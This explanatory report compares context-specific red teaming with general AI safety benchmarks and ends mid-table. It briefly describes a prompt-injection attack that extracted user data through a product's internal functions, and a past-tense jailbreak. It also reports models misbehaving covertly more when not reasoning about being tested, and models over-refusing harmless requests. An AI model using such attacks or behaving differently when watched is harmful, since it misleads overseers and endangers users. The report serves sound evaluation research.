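# Do context-specific red-team findings generalize better than generic safety benchmarks?

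## Two kinds of safety test and what a result can generalize to

To test an AI system for safety, testers give it inputs and check whether it behaves in ways its makers or the public do not want. For example, a chatbot might explain how to make a poison, or an email assistant might pass private messages to a stranger. Developers run these tests before they release a system, and developers, buyers and governments use the results to predict what it will do once people rely on it. The accuracy of that prediction depends heavily on what the testers tested and how they picked their inputs.

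Most of these systems are built around a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to write text in reply to text. People seldom use a model on its own. A deployed system combines the model with instructions, tools, filters, data and users, which can matter as much as the model itself. Microsoft's in-house testers Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) observe in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* that the same model could help someone with creative writing or summarize patient records, and that the medical use carries much more risk.

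A safety benchmark is a fixed set of prompts with a fixed scoring method, which testers use unchanged on many models. A current example is AILuminate, run by the non-profit MLCommons. It has more than 24,000 prompts per language across twelve hazard categories, and MLCommons keeps half of them private for the official test. The scorer, which judges whether a response counts as a failure, is a group of AI models tuned for the job; in other tests it may be a person or a simple rule. The result is a failure rate, the share of tested inputs on which the scorer judges that the system behaved in the unwanted way. MLCommons turns this rate into a public grade. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* reports that 109 models have been tested.

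Red teaming is a search, by people or software, for inputs that make a system fail. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace the idea to a war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which red pieces stood for the enemy. Microsoft's red team had run more than 80 operations on more than 100 products by October 2024. In one operation, testers used prompts in languages with little training data to discover the names of a product's internal functions. They then planted hidden instructions that led the system to write a script calling those functions, ran the script and extracted private user data. A prompt list written for models in general could not have contained this attack, because it depended on one product's internal functions. A context-specific red-team finding is a failure like this one, or a rate of such failures, that testers get by attacking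 one system in the setting where people use it or will use it. When the inputs are attacks, the failure rate is called the attack success rate.

In practice, the two kinds of test are used together. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety results from a company that tests AI models, lists 17 benchmarks and 19 red-teaming competitions since September 2024, in which members of the public try to break anonymous models for prize money. In the competition of 16 to 27 November 2026, the share of attempts that broke a model ranged from 0.3% to 11.4% across 24 models. These contests supply attacks for the company's own tests, which it runs on each new release. Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, also built a fixed benchmark from contest data. The month-long contest targeted AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with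 software tools, and produced 1.8 million attacks, over 60,000 of them successful.

Storing an attack as a fixed prompt changes what it can measure, because a live attacker who fails will try something else. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, a post from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes this as a key difficulty in benchmarking security. Real adversaries adapt their techniques to particular targets, while newer models become robust to well-known static attacks.

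### Tailoring and sampling

The usual contrast between benchmarks and red teaming combines two separate differences: whether the test is general or tailored to a context, and how testers choose the inputs. An adversarial sample consists of inputs chosen because they are likely to cause failure. A representative sample contains inputs in the proportions in which they occur in use. Tailored tests need not be adversarial. The International AI Safety Report, a review by more than 100 experts chaired by Yoshua Bengio, cites a medical study of more than 300,000 real interactions (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The interactions came from one specific setting and were not selected to cause failures, yet models with strong benchmark scores still gave some clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers.

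| | Adversarial sample | Representative sample |
|---|---|---|
| **General** | AILuminate's jailbreak version: standardized attempts to get past a model's safety training, for use on any model | Gray Swan's test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, over 25 scenarios (a near fit) |
| **Tailored to a context** | Microsoft's attack on one product through its internal functions | The 300,000 real medical interactions |

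The cell for general tests on representative samples is the hardest to fill. Gray Swan's cheating test uses ordinary tasks, but the company's researchers wrote them rather than drawing them from a log of what people ask agents to do. AILuminate's standard safety version fits neither column. Its prompts replicate hazardous scenarios, so they are not a cross-section of use, but they do not use attack techniques. Representative sampling has long been uncommon in the field. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that 17.1% chose any of their items by random sampling from a defined range of tasks. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

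Changing the prompts alone can change how well a model scores on safety. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), several leading models earned "Good" or "Very Good" ratings on AILuminate under standard use, but every model tested did worse when the prompts were jailbreak attempts. Both versions of the test are general and differ only in their inputs. A developer who compares an AILuminate safety grade with the findings of a Microsoft-style operation is comparing tests that differ in both inputs and tailoring, and cannot tell which accounts for a difference in the results.

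"Adversarial" here describes the tester's choice of scenario, not the user's intentions. Bullwinkel and colleagues also play harmless users. In several operations, they held long conversations with chatbots while posing as a person in distress, such as someone who had lost a loved one or who spoke of self-harm. These tests count as adversarial because the testers picked the scenario expecting that it might go wrong. Bullwinkel and colleagues also think harmful content is probably worse when it reaches a user who never sought it than when it reaches someone who worked to extract it.

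### Four things a result may generalize to

"Does this finding generalize?" has at least four meanings, and a result can do well on one and badly on another.

A test result may not generalize even to new inputs to the same system. When a tester finds a prompt that makes a chatbot produce something harmful, they do not yet know how often the same prompt would work, because models answer with some randomness. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that the tester also has little insight into why the prompt worked or which other prompts would do the same. A model's refusal of a request may likewise be a poor guide to how it will respond when the request is reworded. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which putting a harmful request into the past tense was enough to get round a model's safety training.

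CAISI has data on whether attacks generalize to other systems. In a competition with over 400 participants and more than 250,000 attempts on 13 leading models, attackers succeeded at least once against every model. Later tests took attacks that had worked on one model and tried them on the others. Attacks that had beaten the more robust models were particularly likely to work on the less robust ones, but the reverse did not hold. A buyer can therefore learn something from a successful attack on a more robust model than their own, but rather little from one on a weaker model. This pattern holds between models, and products add their own layers. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that attacks on a bare model may not turn into vulnerabilities in a finished product, and that testers who ignore the ordinary software around the model will miss other vulnerabilities.

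When a developer acts on a red-team finding, it should no longer predict the same failure in later versions of the product. In one video-processing product, Microsoft's team found an outdated copy of FFmpeg, a common program for handling video, that let an attacker upload a doctored file and possibly reach internal resources. The product's developers updated the program and isolated it, so the finding no longer described the product, which was the purpose of the test. The broader weakness behind the finding might still remain, or the repair might have introduced a new fault. A study that counts how many old attacks still work after release will therefore partly measure how diligent the developer was.

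How much a model's harmful answer contributes to real-world harm depends on who receives it. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, a March 2026 framework for measuring how much AI adds to people's ability to do harm, criticizes red-team exercises for ending once harmful content appears. It argues that they therefore do not show whether anyone could use the content, and that the reports rarely include a comparison with what the same person could have done through a web search. In an explainer on safety evaluations, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a study in which people planned a biological attack with or without a language model. Participants' expertise did more to explain their success than whether they had the model.

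### Three kinds of validity

Psychologists have argued for most of a century about when a test result supports a claim about anything beyond the test. AI researchers have borrowed their vocabulary, and three of the terms matter here.

Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the property it is said to measure. BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about social groups, is supposed to measure bias. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. The ranking by accuracy on BBQ resembled the rankings from reasoning tests more than those from other bias tests. A model may therefore rise on BBQ because it reasons better, even if it is just as biased as before. The problem extends beyond BBQ, since benchmarks for the same safety concept often rank models differently, and *Safety Benchmarks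 as Measurement Instruments* (2026) found that scores also depend on the testing protocol.

Ecological validity, in current usage, is the degree to which test conditions match the conditions of real use that affect the result. Testers usually access a model through a programming interface, while the public uses an app that may search the web. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) found that both the access route and the availability of search changed what models produced. A test through the programming interface may therefore describe a system that few members of the public use. Models may also detect the mismatch. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites an experiment by OpenAI and the testing group Apollo in which models showed more covert misbehaviour when researchers suppressed the models' reasoning about being in a test.

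The psychologist Egon Brunswik, who coined the term "ecological validity" in the mid-twentieth century, meant something narrower. Holleman, Hooge and colleagues (2020), in *The Reality of “Real-Life” Neuroscience*, explain his idea with a person guessing a stranger's age from hair colour, skin and posture. The ecological validity of each cue is its correlation with the stranger's true age. Brunswik's term therefore described a cue in an environment rather than an experiment, and a low value was not a criticism.

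Brunswik used a different term, "representative design", for what he wanted from experiments: scientists should draw the situations from a defined environment, just as they draw their subjects from a defined population. Researchers of his day taught rats that food always lay behind the black door and never behind the white one, so colour predicted food perfectly, which hardly anything does in nature. According to *Keep it real*, he argued that psychologists kept a "double standard" by sampling people carefully but situations hardly at all. In *The ‘Real-World Approach’ and Its Problems*, Holleman, Hooge and colleagues (2020) show how later writers merged representative design with "ecological validity", until the latter came to mean a loose resemblance to real life.

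A benchmark score is a cue that a buyer can use to predict the failure rate after release, which the buyer can't see yet. In Brunswik's sense, a benchmark full of stilted, artificial prompts could have high ecological validity, provided its scores rose and fell with failures in use. In today's sense, which is about resemblance to real use, it would have very little. A lifelike test, meanwhile, may predict nothing. Resemblance is a reason to hope that a test will predict well, but someone still has to check, and the test has to resemble something definite. Brunswik's student Kenneth Hammond called phrases like "real world" "low-grade escape mechanisms" because they let researchers avoid defining the conditions to which a result should apply.

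Predictive validity is the degree to which a score forecasts an outcome measured later, such as the failure rate after release. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) describes it as whether the score predicts performance in deployment. Suppose a bank tests five chatbots, releases each in a different branch and counts the complaints for six months. If the chatbots with the worst scores drew the most complaints, the test had predictive validity for complaints at that bank. This check requires several systems and a record of what happened to each, which is one reason few people do it. Bengio and colleagues mention an experiment in which researchers trained language models to sound warm, and the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice. Their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the more reliable versions, so the scores could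 not have forecast the increase in errors.

### From test results to a failure rate in use

Some of the dispute over the two kinds of test comes down to arithmetic. Divide everything people do with a system into n types of input. Let p be a type's share of all use and f the failure rate on that type. Then the failure rate in use is

F = p₁f₁ + p₂f₂ + … + pₙfₙ

A test on one type of input estimates one f. It contains no information about any p, which has to come from usage records or a guess.

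A hypothetical product receives a million requests. Of these, 99.9% are ordinary, and it fails on 0.1% of them. The other 0.1% are hostile, and it fails on 40% of those.

| Type of request | Number | Failure rate | Failures | Damage, if a hostile failure counts 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 999,000 | 0.1% | 999 | 999 |
| Hostile | 1,000 | 40% | 400 | 40,000 |
| All | 1,000,000 | about 0.14% | 1,399 | 40,999 |

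A red team that attacks this product reports a failure rate of 40%, while a tester with a representative sample reports about 0.14%. Both figures are correct. The first is an attacker's chance of success, and the second is the chance that the product will fail the next customer. Using one in place of the other gives an estimate that is wrong by a factor of nearly 290.

Failures differ in how much damage they do, and a simple count ignores this. If a failure under hostile use does 100 times the damage of one under ordinary use, hostile use accounts for about 98% of all the damage, though it makes up a thousandth of the traffic and under a third of the failures. Hostile use still does more than half the damage if its failures are only about two and a half times as bad as ordinary ones. That ratio is a modest assumption for a system that can move money, but a customer-service bot that can at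 worst be rude may never reach it.

The ranking of two products can depend on whether failures are counted equally or weighted by the damage they do. Suppose a rival product fails on 0.05% of ordinary requests and 60% of hostile ones. With the same traffic, it produces about 1,100 failures against the first product's 1,399, so a representative sample favours the rival. But if each hostile failure does 100 times as much damage as an ordinary one, the rival's total damage is about 60,500 against 40,999, which makes it clearly the worse choice. A representative sample is therefore the right test for estimating how often customers will run into trouble, while finding the worst that a determined person could do requires testing with attacks.

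A representative sample is also a poor way to measure rare types of input. Ten thousand requests drawn at random from this product's traffic would contain about ten hostile ones and perhaps four hostile failures, far too few to tell whether attackers succeed 20% or 60% of the time. A red team can settle that with a few hundred attempts if its attacks resemble those that real attackers use, but they may often not. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite a study of fake web pages that had slipped past an AI phishing detector, in which the attackers had used simple tricks such as cropping an image or stretching a logo, while most academic research concerned far more sophisticated methods. A rate measured with sophisticated attacks may therefore be the wrong f for the hostile row. Rates from different red teams may also not be comparable, since *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) argues that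 attack success rates can be compared only under certain conditions.

The share of traffic that each type of request makes up also changes. If hostile requests rise from 0.1% to 1% of traffic, perhaps because an attack has spread on a forum, the overall failure rate climbs from 0.14% to 0.5% even though the product hasn't changed. A representative sample taken before the rise would not show this increase, but the red team's finding that 40% of hostile requests cause a failure would still hold.

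### What different people want from testing

Some researchers want testers to attack finished products as real attackers would. In *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety*, Wang, Knight and colleagues (2025) at Scale AI argue that no single definition of harmful behaviour fits every product. Writing about crime might be fine for a model that helps novelists but not for one that teaches children mathematics. They want testers to start from a product's own safety rules, specify who would attack it, why and with what access, and then test the whole system, including the monitoring that detects and bans malicious users. Bullwinkel and colleagues reach a similar view from experience. One of their eight lessons is that red teaming "is not safety benchmarking", because a benchmark covers kinds of harm that somebody has already described, and new abilities bring new ones. They still consider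 the methods complementary and value benchmarks for comparing models. Their case studies show that red teams find things benchmarks would miss, but they didn't count failures in the same products after release, so their evidence doesn't show how well those findings predict later failures.

Majumdar and colleagues think much red teaming also falls short of this ideal. In their view, most of it looks for flaws in models and neglects the users and organizations around them, so calling a test "red teaming" does not make it specific to any context. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) offer some support for more context in *Between Rigor and Reality*. They interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks and found a gap between what benchmarks are meant to do and how useful they are for evaluating deployed systems. The sample is small, but benchmark developers have no obvious motive to criticize benchmarks.

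Standard public scores address a different worry, that developers choose their own tests and outsiders cannot check them. *HELM Safety*, a Stanford project by Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, cites a count of 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, only 12 of which had been used to evaluate leading models by March 2024. It also notes that a UK government institute published safety results for five models without naming them. In response, the project ran five benchmarks, including a collection of 38,961 old red-team attacks, on 24 prominent models and published everything. A tailored finding about one product cannot give buyers such a comparison. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment Relevant Through Context Specification* (2026) notes that many organizations adopting AI have no evaluators of their own and must use whatever tests are available. It adds that these tests are rarely designed for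 the questions the organizations care about most.

In the International AI Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues describe limits to both kinds of test. They write that benchmark performance alone does not reliably predict behaviour in the real world, and that red teams can adapt to the specific system and design inputs that bring out its worst behaviour. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise calls red teaming empirically effective at finding vulnerabilities, but adds that red teams sometimes miss them. Bengio and colleagues go further, warning that whole classes of risk may escape a red team, especially one with little time or access, so a clean result does not show that the risk is low. They also cite research that questions whether red-team results are reproducible. The outcome may depend on who is on the team, what instructions they receive,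 how many rounds of attack they get and which tools the model can use, so two competent teams could attack the same product and report quite different rates.

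## What general harm benchmarks measure

*Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, published in November 2026 by Emaan Bilal Khan and Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT, tested whether two benchmarks for the same kind of harm put models in the same order. The rankings agreed for some models and some harms, but disagreed badly for others. A buyer might have expected them to agree, since a benchmark gives every model the same prompts and the same scorer, which ought to make its results more consistent than a red team's.

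### Five benchmarks taken apart

Khan and Hadfield-Menell chose five benchmarks whose makers all took their harm categories from the usage policies of large AI companies, so these benchmarks should agree if any do. The researchers split each benchmark into its prompts and its scorer, which is the judging model with its instructions, rubric and scale. They then applied every scorer to the answers from every prompt set. Of the 25 combinations, five are the original benchmarks and 20 are hybrids.

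The tests covered thirteen open models. Four were ordinary chat models, and three were "abliterated" models, which developers had modified to remove their tendency to refuse. The other six were popular models that developers had trained further, some for medicine or finance. Each model answered each prompt once, and all five scorers graded that same answer, so any difference between scorers on the same prompts comes only from the scoring.

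| Benchmark | What its scorer looks for | Average unsafe score with its own prompts |
|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | Specific harmful details | 0.201 |
| StrongREJECT | An answer that is specific and convincing | 0.211 |
| HarmEval | Anything that raises an ethical concern | 0.568 |
| ForbiddenQuestions | Any level of answer | 0.974 |
| HEx-PHI | How far the answer breaks the usage policy | 2.508 on a scale of 1 to 5 |

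The same 13 models thus have an unsafe rate of about 20% on one benchmark and 97% on another, ForbiddenQuestions. The higher rate comes mainly from ForbiddenQuestions' own scorer, not its prompts. That scorer, a small and fairly old language model, marks almost anything that resembles an answer as unsafe, so it can barely distinguish good models from bad ones. When the other four scorers graded the answers to the same prompts, the unsafe rate fell to between 12% and 45%.

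Changing the scorer affected the results more than changing the prompts did. A model's unsafe rate had a median standard deviation of 0.155 across scorers with the prompts held constant, and 0.099 across prompt sets with the scorer held constant. With a standard deviation of 0.155, a model with an average unsafe rate of 40% could easily get 25% or 55% from a different scorer. But the scorer mattered more for only eight of the 13 models, and the p-value was 0.05, so Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the comparison suggestive. It is safer to conclude that the scorer and the prompts both matter a good deal than that the scorer matters more.

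Differences in how the prompt sets and scorers were built seem to explain some of the variation. JailbreakBench's scorer, which requires specific harmful details, gave the most consistent results across prompt sets. HarmEval's prompts, which were selected with an old toxicity filter, produced the most disagreement among scorers. The filter favours nasty wording over questions with a clearly harmful answer.

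A buyer may not care whether a model scores 20% or 50% if the order of the models stays the same. The order was mostly stable at the extremes but much less stable in the middle. In rankings from 1 (least safe) to 13 (safest), which exclude the ForbiddenQuestions scorer, Google's Gemma 2 always came between 11 and 13, and two of the three abliterated models always came between 1 and 4. One finance model moved across nine of the 13 places depending on the combination, while a medical model and another finance model each moved across six. A clinic or a bank might consider these models, so a general ranking was least dependable for the models with the most specific intended uses.

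### Language models as judges

Most of these scorers are themselves language models, because paying people to read hundreds of thousands of answers costs too much. The choice of judge can reverse a comparison. *Comparison requires valid measurement* cites a jailbreak that, according to a rule-based judge, succeeded 24% of the time against Claude Haiku and 40% of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With ChatGPT as the judge, the figures were 64% and 36%, which made Haiku appear less safe than Sonnet.

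*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four model judges with 6,642 human labels and found that they matched the labels little better than chance. However, people labelled only answers that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, which excluded most plain refusals. Refusals are easy to score, so judges may do much better over a whole benchmark. The result matters most for automated attacks that try thousands of variations and keep whatever the judge marks as a success, because they also keep the judge's mistakes. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest once the researchers corrected for false alarms. Red teams that use model judges have the same problem, even when they tailor their attacks to a product.

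Judges are also generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, and better with explicit harms such as violence, according to *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026). This may partly explain why the finance models' results varied so much in the crossed study.

### Testing whether a label names one harm

Two benchmarks can both have a category called "privacy" without measuring the same thing. In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a way to check, the multitrait-multimethod test, in which each of several traits is measured by several methods. If a questionnaire measures shyness, its results should agree more with observers' ratings of shyness than with a similar questionnaire about diligence. If the two questionnaires agree more closely, their results may reflect how people answer questionnaires,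 such as a habit of ticking "yes".

Khan and Hadfield-Menell treated harms as the traits and benchmarks as the methods. For fraud, they ranked the 13 models on each benchmark's fraud prompts and compared the rankings between benchmarks using rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. The average was 0.842. They then compared each benchmark's fraud ranking with its rankings for every other harm, and the average correlation was 0.813. Fraud passes because the first average is higher. Privacy fails by a wide margin, because its rankings correlated at only 0.290 on average between benchmarks, but at 0.685 with the rankings for other harms from the same benchmark. On average, a model's results for other harms on the same benchmark therefore predict its privacy rank better than its privacy results on another benchmark do.

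| Harm | Same harm, different benchmarks | Different harms, same benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud and deception | 0.842 | 0.813 |
| Adult content | 0.849 | 0.843 |
| Physical harm | 0.803 | 0.797 |
| Economic harm | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Illegal activity | 0.778 | 0.804 |
| Malware | 0.782 | 0.809 |
| Financial advice | 0.630 | 0.659 |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.387 | 0.719 |
| Political campaigning | 0.372 | 0.759 |
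| Privacy | 0.290 | 0.685 |

Only the first four harms pass, and three of them do so by less than 0.01. Even fraud's pass is weak evidence that the benchmarks measure fraud in particular. Fraud has a correlation of 0.813 with other harms, so a model's ranking on one harm largely predicts its ranking on another. This is probably due in part to the choice of models, since models that no longer tend to refuse usually do badly on everything, which raises every correlation in the table.

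Khan and Hadfield-Menell read the prompts on which scorers disagreed most and found many borderline cases, such as questions about how surveillance cameras or data breaches can yield private information. Some scorers penalized any substantial explanation, while others penalized only usable, step-by-step detail. Both rules are defensible, but a general benchmark has to apply one of them to every product.

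The study included only thirteen models. The researchers also matched categories by name, so some of the disagreement may come from prompts about different things. They call this part of the work exploratory. But Desai and colleagues found the same weak agreement in a larger comparison that included 39 safety benchmarks. In some cases, model rankings were more similar between benchmarks with the same answer format than between benchmarks for the same concept. Desai and colleagues add that weak agreement need not mean a benchmark is bad, because two benchmarks may define "bias" or "refusal" in different but reasonable ways.

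### What lies behind a HarmBench score

A single benchmark can also mix several properties in one score. HarmBench, a widely used set of 400 prompts that try to elicit harmful behaviour from models, is one of the five benchmarks in Stanford's HELM Safety project. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) examined whether one property, a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, could explain HarmBench results. They used HELM Safety's published scores for 81 models on 398 of the prompts. The pass rate on HarmBench was 67%. Three other parts of HELM Safety might also measure refusal, but models passed them 92% to 94% of the time, which left too little variation to study.

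Their method, item response theory, comes from the design of school exams. In its basic form, the chance that a model passes a prompt is

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's tendency to refuse, b is the difficulty of the prompt, and a is how sharply the prompt separates models with high θ from models with low θ. Each model has one θ for the whole benchmark. If the score reflects a single property, a model's θ and each prompt's a and b should be enough to predict which prompts the model passes.

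Stewart and colleagues fitted the formula to four fifths of the results and used it to predict the rest, repeating this five times with a different fifth held out each time. They compared versions with one θ per model against a version with three: one for direct requests, one for requests inside a longer scenario, and one for requests to reproduce copyrighted text. The version with three predicted better every time. Its average error (log-loss) was 0.258, against 0.322 for the best version with one. This means the typical probability that the formula gave to the actual result rose from about 72% to 77%.

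The copyright prompts explain much of this. Whether a model can recite a song lyric depends mainly on whether it memorized the lyric in training, which has little to do with its willingness to refuse. When the researchers removed the 100 copyright prompts, splitting the remaining prompts in two still improved the predictions, but only from about 75% to 76%. HarmBench therefore comes much closer to measuring one thing without its copyright prompts, but it still doesn't quite do so.

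The audit also tested whether results depended on which company built the model. If refusal alone decides the results, two models with the same overall tendency to refuse should be equally likely to pass any given prompt, whoever made them. Stewart and colleagues compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models after matching them on that tendency, and the two groups still differed on 13 prompts. When the researchers matched models separately on direct, scenario and copyright prompts, only one difference remained. An apparent difference between developers may therefore come from combining different kinds of behaviour. It may also be real, because the matching relies on the same prompts that it tests and can hide a true difference. Two language models scored every answer, so the whole audit applies to HarmBench as HELM Safety runs it.

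A single score summarizes a model's safety even less well across several benchmarks. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested up to 192 models on eight safety benchmarks and looked for a few underlying properties that would account for the differences between models. One property accounted for 47% of the variance and fitted the data poorly, while three accounted for 77%. The researchers named the three refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm.

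The grouping didn't match the benchmarks' labels very well. Do-Not-Answer tests whether models refuse harmful requests, but its results grouped with those of TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. AdvBench, also a refusal test, grouped with a health benchmark. AdvBench and the health benchmark are the only two of the eight that score answers by simple text matching, so the third "property" may partly be an effect of the scoring method. Campbell and Fiske designed their test to detect this kind of effect.

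Stricter models also tend to refuse more harmless requests, which a harm benchmark alone can't show. Models that did well on HarmBench tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which checks whether a model answers harmless requests that look dangerous. The correlation between the two kinds of test was around −0.7. A hospital that picked a chatbot for its high HarmBench score might get one that refuses to discuss overdoses with its nurses.

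Agreement is weaker still among benchmarks for AI agents. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) compared the rankings of 12 models on four of them. Agreement was 0.10 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (identical rankings), no better than chance. This isn't surprising, since the four cover different dangers, but it means that no single one measures "agent safety" as a whole.

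AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. It counts a failed attempt as safe, so a weak model can look safe because it couldn't complete the task. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that the small model Llama 3.1 8B ranked safest of 18 on AgentHarm but was second worst at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the information its tools returned.

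### Safety scores and general ability

In 2024 the main worry about safety benchmarks was that they measured intelligence rather than safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) combined 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into a capability score for each model and compared it with the model's results on safety benchmarks. Around half of the safety benchmarks were strongly correlated with capability, including TruthfulQA at 81%. A company could therefore train a larger model and advertise its higher scores on these benchmarks as progress on safety.

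The correlation between a model's general capability and its safety score varies by benchmark. Ren and colleagues found correlations between −28% and −43% for three kinds of jailbreak on HarmBench, so more capable models were, if anything, somewhat less safe. The correlation was strongly negative on tests of dangerous knowledge, as expected, because a model that can answer more chemistry questions can also answer more questions about chemical weapons.

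Work on newer models supports a narrower version of the claim. In their study of agent benchmarks, Wang and colleagues measured general knowledge with two standard exams. Among 21 models from 2024 and 2025, knowledge had almost no correlation with resistance to jailbreaks (0.08). The correlation was 0.34 in a larger group of 41, but the difference between the groups could be due to chance. Knowledge did correlate with success on R-Judge, which tests whether a model can spot unsafe behaviour in records of what agents did, but how strongly depended on the metric. The correlation with one of the exams was 0.71 for accuracy on safe and unsafe records together, and 0.16 for the share of safe records that a model correctly cleared.

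The pattern makes sense if recognizing danger depends largely on knowledge, while refusing to take part in it depends more on how a developer trained the model. Ren and colleagues suggested a similar distinction in 2024 but warned that each benchmark still has to be measured. A buyer who sees a high safety score should therefore ask whether the test measured the model's knowledge or its willingness to refuse. The buyer should also check how the headline score is calculated, because on R-Judge's official metric, a program that answers "unsafe" to everything would beat five of the 21 models that Wang and colleagues tested.

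### A case for coarse comparison

General benchmarks are still useful despite these criticisms. In the crossed study, models at the two ends of the ranking stayed there under almost any combination of prompts and scorer. For six of the ten harms, including fraud, malware and physical harm, rankings from different benchmarks correlated at about 0.8. In Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' results, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlated at 0.89, although different teams built them. AgentHarm's ranking also matched a separate jailbreak test fairly well, at 0.72 after adjustment for knowledge. A company can cheaply use a general benchmark to exclude models that comply with nearly any harmful request, and the choice among the better benchmarks makes little difference.

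This use is real but limited. Almost any test would separate a carefully trained chat model from one whose makers had removed its refusals, but few buyers choose between those two. They usually choose among respectable models with similar scores, where the crossed study found the least stability. Small samples of models also make findings in either direction less certain. Wang and colleagues first found a clear trade-off between two benchmarks in seven models (a correlation of −0.64), but it disappeared in 18 models (0.02). The crossed study had only 13 models, so some of its correlations for particular harms could shift considerably if someone repeated it with more.

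### From scores to harm in use

Benchmark makers seldom try to connect their scores with what happens outside the test. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks. Of these, 170 covered only known risks that the makers had specified in advance, and 166 relied mainly or only on the share of answers that passed or failed. Just 36 distinguished between more and less severe harms, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for their scale. Of the 210, 143 tested an isolated model in a single exchange. The reviewers sorted the benchmarks by hand and present the counts as rough trends, but the differences are large enough that some sorting errors would not reverse them. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) surveyed 373 studies and found no broad safety test that organizations apply consistently to the leading models.

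Yu and colleagues propose multiplying a model's failure rate on a benchmark by how often people make that kind of request. Claude 3 Haiku, for example, failed to refuse 2.2% of a benchmark's prompts about self-harm and 4.9% of those about hate. In WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, 0.05% of requests were about self-harm and 0.14% were about hate. The estimate is therefore about 1 self-harm failure and 7 hate failures per 100,000 requests of all kinds. That is about a sixfold difference, compared with about a twofold difference in the benchmark.

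This applies the previous section's sum of shares and failure rates to real data, and it improves on a raw score. But it assumes that a model fails as often on real requests about self-harm as on the benchmark's prompts about it, and nobody in the review checked that assumption against a record of actual failures. All the other work here has the same gap. The crossed study, the HarmBench audit and the analyses of capability compare test results with other test results. Wang and colleagues went furthest by adding outside measures, including a simulated customer-service job and fictional scenarios that gave models an incentive to commit blackmail, but they state that "none estimates deployment harm".

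Agreement between benchmarks can't fill this gap, because it only loosely limits how well they predict harm in use. If two benchmarks' rankings correlate at r, both can correlate with the true order of harm at up to √((1 + r)/2). For privacy, r is 0.29 and the limit is 0.80, so two benchmarks that barely agree could both be good predictors, each measuring a different part of the problem. Agreement also doesn't guarantee a minimum correlation with harm. Two fraud benchmarks that correlate at 0.84 could both be unrelated to real fraud, for instance if both consist of blunt requests for scam emails while actual fraudsters ask for help with an ordinary-looking invoice.

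## The same models tested alone and inside deployment software

Most of the benchmarks in the previous section test a model without the software that surrounds it in a product. Much of that software is scaffolding, which splits up tasks, calls tools or combines several answers into one. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) gave six models the same benchmark questions with and without scaffolding.

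### One set of questions, four set-ups

Gringras preregistered the study by publishing the hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting the data, which makes it harder to pick an analysis because of its result. Gringras tested the versions available in February 2026 of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek V3.2 and Mistral Large 2.

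The models answered 2,617 questions from four benchmarks. BBQ tests for bias, TruthfulQA tests for misconceptions, and a third benchmark tests for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever users believe. The fourth combines XSTest and OR-Bench and counts both harmful answers and needless refusals as failures. The study had 60,112 scored answers after excluding faulty records.

| Set-up | How it handles a question | Answers scored safe |
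|---|---|---|
| Direct access | The model answers once. | 75.9% |
| ReAct | The model alternates between reasoning and simple tools, such as a calculator, for up to five rounds. | 75.1% |
| Multi-agent | The model answers, a second copy criticizes the answer, and the first may revise it once. | 75.0% |
| Map-reduce | The model splits the question into smaller ones, answers each separately and combines the answers. | 68.6% |

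The ReAct and multi-agent scaffolds each lowered the average by 0.8 percentage points. Gringras had decided in advance that a change of less than 2 points was too small to affect a release decision, and the uncertainty ranges for both scaffolds lay entirely within that margin. This is stronger evidence of a negligible effect than failing to find a difference, which can happen just because a study is small. Map-reduce lowered the average by 7.3 points, or about one extra unsafe answer for every 14 questions.

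These averages combine gains and losses. The next table gives the change from direct access on each benchmark, in percentage points.

| Benchmark | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
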